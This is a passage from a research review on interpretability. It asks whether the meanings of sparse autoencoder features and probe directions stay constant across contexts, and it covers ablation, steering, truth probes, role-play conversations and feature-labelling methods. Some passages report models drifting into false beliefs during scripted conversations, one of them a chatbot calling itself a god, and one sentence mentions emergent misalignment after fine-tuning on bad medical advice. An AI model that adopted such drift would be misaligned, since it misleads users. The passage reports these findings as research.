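| A few dimensions | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No defined pattern | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
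| Total with enough contexts | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Only 25 of these 10,632 features, or about 0.2%, had one consistent direction, and they were no more common among value-like features than among pointer-like ones. But among features whose effects had a defined pattern, the effects lay within a few dimensions for over 40% of value-like features and only 4% of pointer-like ones.

A feature with diffuse effects can still matter a great deal. Hoang and colleagues removed all the features selected for a task at once and counted how many prompts the model still answered correctly. Removing nine TopK features reduced its accuracy on Word Content from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine control features with similar activations reduced it to only 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing controls in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, but the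 difference was sometimes small. For the ReLU autoencoder on the copying task, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected features and 98.3% after removing the controls.

### Whether varied effects mean a varied role

The researchers' selection method is a reason to be cautious about concluding that pointer-like features change their meaning from prompt to prompt. They only chose features that were active on prompts with many different correct answers. If such a feature helps the model reach those answers, removing it has to affect different tokens in different prompts.

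Suppose a copying feature always raises the logit of the word to be copied by 2 and does nothing else. Removing it lowers the logit of "enlarged" by 2 in one prompt, "apple" in another and "car" in a third. These effects are at right angles to one another, so $C_{\text{ray}}$ is 0, the score expected of a feature with no consistent effect. Yet the label "raises the word that came next last time" is true of the feature in every prompt. In Kaplan's terms, the feature has a constant character. Hoang and colleagues similarly write that a shared role need not produce a shared direction in the logits.

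The accuracy results support this reading, because accuracy is measured against each prompt's own correct answer. The effects of the Word Content features look scattered when measured over the whole vocabulary, but removing the features together makes the model miss the correct answer on most prompts. Nobody has yet tested whether removing a single feature consistently lowers the logit of the correct answer across prompts. A constant role is therefore a plausible explanation of the diffuse effects, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

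*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives direct evidence that one internal state can keep its content while its effects vary. The study trained a language model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers then changed the model's activation at one written state to encode the opposite bit, without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the altered bit on 80% and 91% of test items, compared with about 2% for comparable edits in random directions.

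The researchers then kept the altered bit and changed the next move, and the model's next state changed accordingly. The same edit therefore led to different outputs, depending on the move. The simplest description is that the activation always meant "the bit is now 1" and the model applied different moves to it. This is an unusually clear case because the researchers had trained the model to write out its states and knew the rules it had to follow. Few features in an ordinary model can be checked against a known rule.

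The results for value-like features are harder to explain this way. Their effects on the logits vary a surprising amount, given that one would expect a feature for France to favour "France" everywhere. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing such a feature might raise the logits for the names of rival countries after one phrasing and shift the model towards another language after a different one.

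The test is also very demanding, because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers the logit for "France" by 3 but also slightly changes thousands of other logits, and that these small changes have a combined length of 3 and no overlap between one context and the next. The cosine similarity between any two effects is then 9/18, or 0.5. The feature fails the test, even though a reader who used its label to predict what happens to "France" would be right every time. To reach 0.8, the shared part has to make up 80% of the squared length of the effect.

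Some of the value-like features also probably have little to do with countries. The search selected 12,900 features from the ReLU dictionary, nearly a fifth of the total. Many of them may be only slightly connected to the task, and a slight effect can vary more from context to context.

Features whose effects formed several tight groups could support contextualism. For example, a feature that stood for coffee in recipes and coffins in obituaries would probably have one group of effects for each. Only 12 of the value-like features and none of the pointer-like selections showed this pattern, and Hoang and colleagues warn that the groups might reflect different prompt templates rather than different meanings. But their prompts were poorly suited to finding such features, since a feature with one meaning in questions about cities and another in cookery would have shown only the first. The study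 also covers only one layer of one fairly small model, and the predictions of later layers, where less computation remains, might vary less.

The study does refute the strictest form of the effect claim, that removing a feature changes the logits in the same direction in every context. In this model, that was false for nearly every feature with enough data to test.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

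The experiments described so far measure a feature's effects by running the model on particular texts. Liu and Deng instead use only the model's weights, multiplying a feature's direction by the weight matrices to see which parts of the network the feature could influence. Since the weights don't change between inputs, the result is the same in every context, which makes it an attractive basis for a fixed label.

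With the unembedding, this gives the tokens a feature promotes, as in a label based on outputs. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if it meets three conditions: its top ten tokens have similar spellings, those tokens have similar vectors in the model, and the scores concentrate on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B met all three.

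These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs used. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. In the smaller Gemma model, the share ranged from 50% with looser cut-offs to 10% with stricter ones. The requirement for similar spellings also excludes features that favour a coherent set of words with dissimilar spellings, so the figures don't show that three-quarters of features have no describable effect on the output. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama, almost no features in the first layers clearly favoured particular output tokens, while over half of those in the last layer did.

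Liu and Deng then tested whether these predictions held when the model was running. They removed 100 semantic features per layer and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. For each one, they also removed a comparison feature from the same layer, which was active at the same position and had a direction of similar length but no coherent tokens. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of the pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and about 0.1 or less for comparison features.

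Other features mainly affect where the next layer's attention heads attend. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can attend to. Both are sums over active features, so if we ignore normalization and constant terms, the head's score for an earlier token is

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\, s_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the current token, $g_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the earlier token, and $s_{ij}$ is a fixed number that depends only on the two features' directions and the head's weights.

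The formula shows how a feature with fixed weights can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose the coffee feature has an activation of 2 at the current token, and its $s_{ij}$ is 0.5 with a feature for drinks and −0.5 with a feature for wood. If the drinks feature has an activation of 3 at an earlier token, the coffee feature raises the head's score for that token by 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. If the wood feature has an activation of 3 there instead, the coffee feature lowers the score by 3. A complete list of the coffee feature's $s_{ij}$ values would be true in every context, but it would need an entry for every other feature in the dictionary at every head, which would make it too long to use as a label.

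Liu and Deng simulated each feature's attention over the whole dictionary and looked for features whose attention went almost entirely to ten or fewer others in at least one head. About 40% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 54% in Gemma 2 9B met this criterion, but only 10% in Llama did. In at least 93% of pairs, removing such a feature changed the head's attention more than removing a comparison feature did. A label that names a topic may correctly describe the inputs for these features but leave out their main effect.

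The ablations confirm that the weights are a good guide to a feature's effects, but not that those effects are the same in every context. Liu and Deng tested each feature on only one prompt, the one that activated it most strongly. The feature might have a different effect on a prompt where it is weaker or where other features are active.

### Features that stand for a single token

The best candidates for a constant effect are features tied to one word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single vocabulary item and its close variants, in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They removed such features in every layer and checked whether the logit of the corresponding token fell. The fall was statistically significant in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, layer and kind of autoencoder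 they tested.

This is good evidence that the effects of these features have a typical direction, but it is based on averages, which can hide exceptions in particular texts. Many of the effects were also tiny. Removing a feature for a digit or number changed the logit by more than 0.1 in 58% of cases, compared with only 13% for a feature for an ordinary noun.

Removing a feature from an early layer disrupted the computation in later layers, whereas removing one from a late layer changed the output directly. The effect also depended on the autoencoder. With one widely used set of dictionaries for Llama, the token recovered nearly all its former rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time after the removal, as if other parts of the network carried the same information. Cho and colleagues found that features for the same token in the same model could be important in one kind of dictionary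 and redundant in another. So even with a label as simple as "the word river", a reader can't tell how much the output depends on the feature.

### Input features and output features

Labels written from activating texts are often a poor guide to how steering with a feature changes the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that this is because most features are either input features, which mainly respond to what is in the text, or output features, which mainly make certain tokens more likely.

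To tell them apart, the researchers took the 20 output tokens that a feature's direction favours most. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score measures how much the model's prediction moves towards the list when they turn the feature up strongly. If $r$ is the rank of the best-placed token from the list, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, they compute

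$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

with and without the intervention. The output score is the difference.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. It was active on the word "primary", which also topped its list. But when Arad and colleagues turned it up after "She saw a", the model mostly wrote words that go with "primary" rather than "primary" itself. At a moderate setting it wrote about a teacher, and at a high one it repeated "school", with only an occasional "primary". A feature in layer 22 had a low input score and a high output score. Its list consisted of forms of "hair", and none of its activating tokens were on that list, but turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

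The "primary" feature's behaviour makes sense if the feature represents that the current word is "primary". The model then predicts what usually follows that word, which is often "school". Similarly, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and a feature for "long" made it write "term". In an article about medicine, however, the natural word after "primary" is "care". A label such as "the word primary" can therefore be true whenever the feature is active, even though the feature's effect on the output changes with the text. To predict that effect, a reader needs to know both the label and what the model would do with the word in that context.

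Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma models. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have low input scores and high output scores. Few features scored high on both. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, which matters for Hoang and colleagues' results because their features came from the middle of one of these models.

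Selecting features by output score made steering more effective, but by less than the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report on the steering benchmark AxBench. That figure compares their results with the scores the benchmark's creators had published for sparse autoencoders, which Arad and colleagues' features beat even without filtering. The strictest filter raised the score of their own features from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that choosing features only by how well their activations match a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Features whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about as well as one another, which suggests that feature splitting had spread one effect across several of them.

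The output score comes from a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,". A high score means that a feature can push the model towards certain words after that prompt, but it doesn't guarantee the same effect in the middle of a legal contract or a poem.

### Steering that works on some prompts and not on others

Most evidence about how steering varies between prompts comes from steering vectors, which researchers make without a sparse autoencoder. They collect pairs of prompts that differ in one behaviour, such as agreeing or disagreeing with the user, and average the difference in the model's activations across the pairs. Adding this vector to the activations should make the behaviour more likely.

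For many behaviours, a feature has the expected effect on average but not in every context. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The size of the effect varied from question to question, and steering was unreliable for many of the behaviours. Braun also cites earlier work in which steering had almost no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

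The label "agreeableness" would be wrong about such a vector's effects in some contexts. But the vector may not correspond to anything the model uses. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of activation were well separated along the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar correlation between separation and successful steering across several families of models. When the differences point in many directions, their average may match few of them. The vector's mixed effects are then a sign that nobody has found a single direction for the behaviour, rather than that a single direction changes its meaning. This explanation doesn't cover a direction that first separates two kinds of statement well and then reverses during a conversation.

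Steering also tends to put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Shih and colleagues examined one standard kind of steering vector in a Qwen model turning verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the model's activations when it was doing the task and when it wasn't. At full length, they had 54% and 82% of the effect of a reference intervention that replaced the activations in all the remaining layers, but less than 2% after the researchers shrank them to the length of that difference.

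An effect that appears only at such strengths is weak evidence of what a direction ordinarily does. This also applies to some of the coffee features, which changed the model's answer only when Ronge and colleagues multiplied their directions by 5 or 10. Ablation is a better test in this respect because it removes only what the feature contributes in a given text.

Shih and colleagues also tried to find out what their vectors were pushing the model towards by changing which output word stood for which answer while keeping the task the same. Without steering, the models followed the new scheme. The steering vector's effect did not reverse to match it, and part of that effect remained tied to the same literal word. A label such as "gives the correct answer" would have fitted the vector well under the original scheme and failed under the new one, even though part of the vector's effect on the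 output had not changed.

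## Directions whose meaning appears to change during a conversation

A label can also stop being accurate partway through a single text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction that separated true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation but put many of them in the wrong order by the end. The model's weights and the direction stayed the same, and only the preceding text grew longer. This looks like the variation between inputs that contextualism requires.

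The direction came from a probe, not a sparse autoencoder. A probe gives every answer a positive or negative score, so its ranking can reverse. A sparse autoencoder feature has no negative activations, so a similar change would mean the feature became active on false answers and inactive on true ones. The study doesn't test whether this happens.

### Scoring true and false answers

Lampinen and colleagues used yes/no questions and balanced the correct answers between yes and no, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the word "yes". Generic questions were about basic science (such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space) and the model's identity (such as whether it is a large language model). Other questions were about the subject of one particular conversation.

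The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B each question with both possible answers in turn, as if the model had written them, and recorded the activation at "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to distinguish factual answers from the rest. The result is a direction they called factuality. An answer's score, $\phi$, is positive if the probe classifies the answer as factual and negative if it doesn't. To summarise a set of $n$ questions, they computed a margin, $M$:

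$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\phi_i^{+} - \phi_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $\phi_i^{+}$ is the score of the factual answer to question $i$ and $\phi_i^{-}$ is the score of the other answer. A negative margin means the probe ranks the false answers higher overall.

Take the question "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about subjective conscious experience and to which the researchers count "No" as the factual answer. With invented scores, a reversal could look like this:

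| | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 3 − (−2) = 5 |
| After the conversation | −4 | −1 | −4 − (−1) = −3 |

In this example, the probe classifies both answers as non-factual after the conversation, but it scores "Yes" as the less non-factual of the two. The real scores in the conversation about consciousness showed some of this general shift, so a negative margin alone doesn't mean that the probe classifies the false answer as true.

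### Opposite day

The researchers began with a probe trained on questions with no preceding text. They then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of the real answer to every question. Next, the prompt gave two examples of reversed answers, one stating that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. On science questions that the probe had not seen, the margin shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics, found the same way, also reversed.

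The label "factual" was probably wrong for this direction from the start. In most conversations, the true answer is also the one the model is expected to give, so a probe trained only on ordinary questions can't distinguish the two. During opposite day the two answers differ, and the direction followed the expected one.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and labelled them by the real answer. The refitted direction, which they used for the main experiments, ranks true answers higher whether or not the model has been told to reverse its answers.

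### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

In one conversation, from an earlier paper that one of the researchers co-wrote, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, so the researchers replayed both as if it had.

In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's subject. Gemma's own answers changed similarly. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

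| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered every question about chakras incorrectly but 95% of the general questions correctly. The boundary between general and specific questions isn't perfectly sharp, since accuracy on questions about the model's identity fell to 63.3% in a conversation where it claims to be a god. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result because people dispute whether language models are conscious.

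The researchers found a similar reversal when Gemma wrote its own replies instead of following somebody else's script. They kept the user's side of the consciousness conversation the same, except where Gemma's replies required changes. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model's layers, as soon as a probe could reliably detect factual answers, and persisted in later layers.

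### Changing sides, stories and smaller models

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin moved back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. A late correction had a weaker effect. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies to the chakra conversation, the margin rose substantially but stayed negative.

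Fiction changed the margin much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the scores for questions about it. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one being tested had a larger effect, but still much less than the conversations. Reading false claims is therefore not enough to produce the full reversal. It seems to matter that the text presents the model as the speaker making them.

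The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change, possibly because it makes less use of earlier text. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without a preceding conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for the other tests.

They also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction that scores a question's two answers consistently, without using information about which answers are true. It showed similar reversals and was less reliable overall, since after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

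To test steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be "yes". Adding this direction without earlier text made the model more likely to answer "yes". It had the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made the model more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras.

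The steering result is good evidence that one intervention can have opposite effects at different points in a text. It doesn't show what the factuality direction does, because that direction comes from activations recorded after the answer is in the text. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they tested few conversations and concepts and don't know what mechanism causes the reversals. Asking a question may also change the role the model is playing, which would affect the measurement.

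### Three readings of a reversed direction

An answer's score is the product of the probe's direction $u$ and the activation $h$, plus a constant. The constant cancels in the margin, so each question contributes

$$u \cdot (h^+ - h^-)$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the activations for the factual and the non-factual answer. Since $u$ is fixed, the margin can reverse only if the activations change. What is in dispute is what an activation's position along $u$ represents.

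A contextualist can say that the direction's meaning changed during the conversation, from truth to something else, perhaps falsehood. The generic questions are a problem for this reading, because the same direction still ranked true answers about science higher at the end of the chakra conversation. At that point, it would have to represent truth for questions about sound and falsehood for questions about chakras. This is possible if the relevant context includes the question, but then the direction's meaning depends on the topic as well as the stage of the conversation.

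An invariantist can reply that the label was wrong and that the direction always meant something like "true according to the role being played". Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation of their results, though they don't propose this exact label. The label explains why the margin changed with the side of the argument and why stories had little effect. But it doesn't quite fit opposite day, when the model's role is to give false answers and the refitted direction still ranks the true ones higher. "What the character being played would believe" fits better, because someone playing opposite day still believes that the Earth is smaller than the sun, while a guru who praises chakras presumably believes in them. Like other relabelling replies, this one is worth accepting only if the new label predicts results that nobody used to choose it.

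Alternatively, the direction may have meant "true" throughout, and the representations of the answers moved. In that case, the model came to represent false claims about chakras as true, and the direction correctly reflected the change. The two-sided argument makes this less plausible, at least if the direction tracks a settled assessment, because the assessment would have to reverse with almost every message. But in questions about consciousness, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the word "you" might refer to the language model at first and to a conscious character later. "Yes" could then be true of the character without any change in the direction's meaning.

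### What would separate the readings

One useful test is to fit a new probe late in the conversation. If a different direction now separates true from false claims about chakras, and later layers use it as they used the old one, the old direction has lost its earlier role. If the best direction is the old one with its sign reversed, researchers have to check whether later layers have also reversed how they use it. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) illustrates the method with a direction for agreement in discussions. Classifiers trained separately at each turn gave directions that shifted systematically, and those from neighbouring turns were the most similar. Random fitting errors would also make the directions differ, but they wouldn't produce this pattern.

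Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured a related change in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false completion from the activation for a true one, once with relevant context and once without. They then computed the angle between the two difference vectors:

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_c \cdot v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_{nc}\rVert}\right)$$

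The vectors $v_c$ and $v_{nc}$ are the differences with and without context. They were nearly at right angles in early layers and much closer in direction in the middle layers, but the average angle between them never reached zero. This angle was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training than when the context agreed with it.

This shows that context changes how true and false completions differ, but not that it changes what a shared truth direction represents. Each difference vector also includes anything else that distinguishes the two completions, such as whether the model is supporting or rejecting the statement. A small rotation can also reverse a margin. If $h^+ - h^-$ turns from 80 to 100 degrees from the probe's direction, its contribution to the margin becomes negative, even though most of the vector is unchanged.

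To distinguish a direction for truth from one for a character's beliefs, researchers need cases where the two conflict. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical characters who would have accepted some false claims. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. They compared such claims with other false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

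In Llama 3.3 70B, neither a prompt describing the character nor examples of the character's answers moved the accepted falsehoods into the range of true statements, though they scored somewhat higher than the rejected ones. After fine-tuning on a character's dialogue, their scores rose by an average of only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The direction that separated accepted from rejected falsehoods was almost at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003.

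If the truth direction in this study had meant "what the character believes", the aether's existence should have scored as true. This is evidence against assuming that every direction labelled "truth" follows the role being played. Role-play could still explain the Gemma results, because the models, probes and kinds of role-play differed. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly scored statements in the user's message rather than the model's own answers, but they report similar results for statements placed in the model's turn.

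They also found a direction that clearly changed, but the change came from further training. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Truth probes fitted before and after such training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58. Refitting a probe can therefore reveal that a direction has moved, but this case isn't contextualism, because the weights changed.

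*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) supports a different replacement label, "the answer the model is keeping to", for a direction first labeled "correct". The study trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions to predict whether they were correct, then applied the same probe after the user replied. The probe's score rose both when the model repeated a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. After users suggested wrong answers, the probability that a correct answer scored above an incorrect one fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

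The new label doesn't generalise well across models. The rise on repeated wrong answers passed a test on new questions in Qwen2.5-7B, with supporting evidence from Llama-3-8B, but it failed the test in four other models. The evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't show that the model uses the direction to decide whether to keep an answer.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by "The children are wet". They moved the premise's activation along a truth direction and measured where the second statement's activation then fell along it. The results suggest that the direction helps the model infer the second statement from the premise. A direction that means "true" should be somewhat sensitive to context, since whether the children are wet depends on the scene.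 But unrelated premises often changed the probes' scores for the second statement too, which suggests that the probes detected something besides truth.

Researchers could use the same method on the chakra conversation. If moving a claim towards "factual" made the model accept its consequences both before and after the conversation, the direction would have kept its role, and the reversal would come from a change in the claims' positions along it. If the same movement made the model accept the consequences at first but reject them later, that would be better evidence that the direction's content had changed. Neither result would show whether the model was using its own assessment or a character's, so the test would also need claims on which the two differ.

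### Words that take on a new arrangement

Lampinen and colleagues compare their results to an earlier experiment in which a prompt seemed to give familiar words new relations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of these words, each next to the previous one on the grid. The model never saw the grid, but with enough text it learned to predict words that could come next.

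The researchers averaged the activations for each word and plotted them along their first two principal components, the two directions in which the averages varied most. As the sequence grew, the plot came to resemble the grid. To measure the fit, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each pair twice, so moving two neighbours from a distance of 3 to 1 lowers their contribution from 18 to 2. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that reorganising its representations allows the model to do the task. They connected the result to conceptual-role theories, under which a word's new relations would give it a new meaning.

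The days of the week gave a different result. Their activations normally form a ring in calendar order, and the researchers placed the days on a new ring in a different order. The old ring remained in the first two principal components, while the new one appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the new order. This fits invariantism well, because the directions that represent calendar order continued to do so while other directions came to represent the new order.

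*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 reply in ICLR Blogposts, offers a simpler explanation of the grid. It attributes the predictions to attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. These heads depend on others that add information about the preceding word to each position. Any word that came after "apple" earlier is its neighbour on the grid, so copying it is always a valid move.

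Removing the 32 strongest copying heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid visible. Removing the 32 strongest previous-word heads reduced accuracy to about 0.30 and destroyed the grid. Removing 32 other heads at random reduced it only to about 0.85. The article then shows that the grid can arise without any learning, by giving each word a random vector $e_i$ and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors:

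$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

$N(i)$ is the set of words next to word $i$. One round of this mixing was enough to make the grid appear in a plot of the principal components.

If this explanation is right, the activation for "apple" contains one representation of "apple" and another of the preceding word, and each could keep the same label throughout the text. But the toy calculation is much simpler than the real network, and it doesn't explain why the grid appears so late when the previous-word heads are active from the start.

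jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated the main result of Park and colleagues, so the dispute is about what the grid does, not whether it exists. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could still use such an arrangement after several other tokens, and its title gives the result. The appearance of a new structure in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it as a new meaning for the words.

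### Features that depend on earlier text

Sparse autoencoders process each token's activation separately, whatever came before it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to an assumption about language. An autoencoder's training loss adds up a separate penalty for each token. Read as a statement about probability, it treats the list of feature activations $f_t$ at each token as independent of the others:

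$$P(f_1, \ldots, f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda \lVert f_t \rVert_1}$$

If that were true, a recipe feature being active at one token would give no reason to expect it at the next. But in the language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. The activations also became more complex as a text went on, whereas under the formula about the same number of features should be active at every position. An autoencoder with too few active features may therefore use different sets of features for activations that are close together. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this contributes to feature splitting.

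Lampinen and colleagues cite this work when they warn against assuming that features have the same meaning throughout a text. But independence and constant meaning are separate assumptions. A coffee feature could be active on twenty tokens in a row, which violates independence, and still represent coffee every time. Such violations are a reason to expect poorly chosen features, and only indirectly a reason to expect features whose meanings change.

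Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}$$

The predictable part, $x_{p,t}$, comes from an attention layer that combines information from earlier tokens. The novel part, $x_{n,t}$, is what remains, and a sparse autoencoder represents it with a few features. If the predictable part is (4, 0) and the actual activation is (4, 3), the novel part is (0, 3). The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel part, so the predictable part can stay much the same from token to token without adding to the penalty.

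This system, trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, reconstructed them about as well as ordinary autoencoders did. On 50 stories written for the test, the predictable part was similar for tokens within the same event and less similar across events. In conversations, this part separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly over time. Ordinary sparse autoencoder features and the novel part did neither well.

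The system also helped with sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Grouping words by their ordinary autoencoder features tended to give the misleading reading, while grouping them by the predictable part gave the correct one. In the task of Park and colleagues, the predictable part showed the grid clearly. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the model's next prediction as expected for four of nine words. The same replacement didn't work with the other kinds of features.

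Temporal Feature Analysis relaxes the assumption of independence but still treats the novel part as independent from token to token. When the researchers trained the system on a late layer of a Llama model, its predictable part didn't serve its intended purpose. They suggest that ordinary sparse autoencoders may suit late layers better, because the model discards some of the context there as it prepares to predict the next token.

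The method doesn't yet produce labels for context. The usual labelling procedure works on the novel features, such as those for optimism, universities and slang. The predictable part uses many features at once, and Lubana and colleagues interpret it through similarities and plots instead of short descriptions. If a role in a conversation determines what a direction such as "factuality" represents, the predictable part is a reasonable place to look for that role, but researchers would still have to find it and test whether changing it reverses the direction.

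## Labels with conditions, and descriptions of single activations

When no short label fits a feature in every context, researchers can write a longer one that covers more of its behaviour. They can also stop giving features permanent labels and instead describe what the model represents at a single token in a text. Such a description only has to be accurate for that activation, whereas a longer label still has to fit every future activation of the feature.

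### Several concepts for one feature

In the usual labelling procedure, a language model reads a mixed set of examples and writes one description. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) first sort the examples into groups. They collect 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and use a clustering algorithm to divide them into five groups by content. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a label for each group, based on the 20 excerpts in it that activate the feature most strongly. If the five labels are very similar, the researchers consider the feature monosemantic.

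OpenAI's 2023 labelling project marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM gave it labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. PRISM gave another feature five labels, nearly all of which mentioned units of time.

To score a label, the researchers generated texts that fit it and compared them with unrelated control texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the feature more strongly than a control text does, so a label no better than chance scores 0.5. They compared PRISM with two methods that produce one label per feature. One is the original method of Bills and colleagues, which uses only activating texts. The other, from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2025), also gives the labelling model information about the feature's effects, such as the tokens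 its direction promotes.

| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Bills and colleagues | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The first row makes PRISM look much better than it is, because it compares the best of five labels with a single label. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels written for other neurons, the best of five scored 0.65, slightly more than the single labels Bills and colleagues had written for the right neurons. PRISM's labels do contain information, since they average 0.65, well above the borrowed labels' average of 0.52. But PRISM's average is almost the same as the score for a single label.

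The average is also a fairer test of whether a neuron has several meanings. If a neuron responds to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, texts containing any of these should activate it more than control texts do, so all of its labels should score well. If the best label scores well but the average is much lower, that suggests some labels describe what the excerpts in a group have in common rather than what activates the neuron.

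For Gemma's features, the average is below chance. The scoring formula may be partly responsible, because it counts ties as failures, and a sparse feature is inactive on many texts of both kinds. The labels based partly on outputs did as well as PRISM's best labels on GPT-2 Small and slightly better on Gemma. The test doesn't measure their main advantage, though, because it checks only when a feature is active, not how it affects the output.

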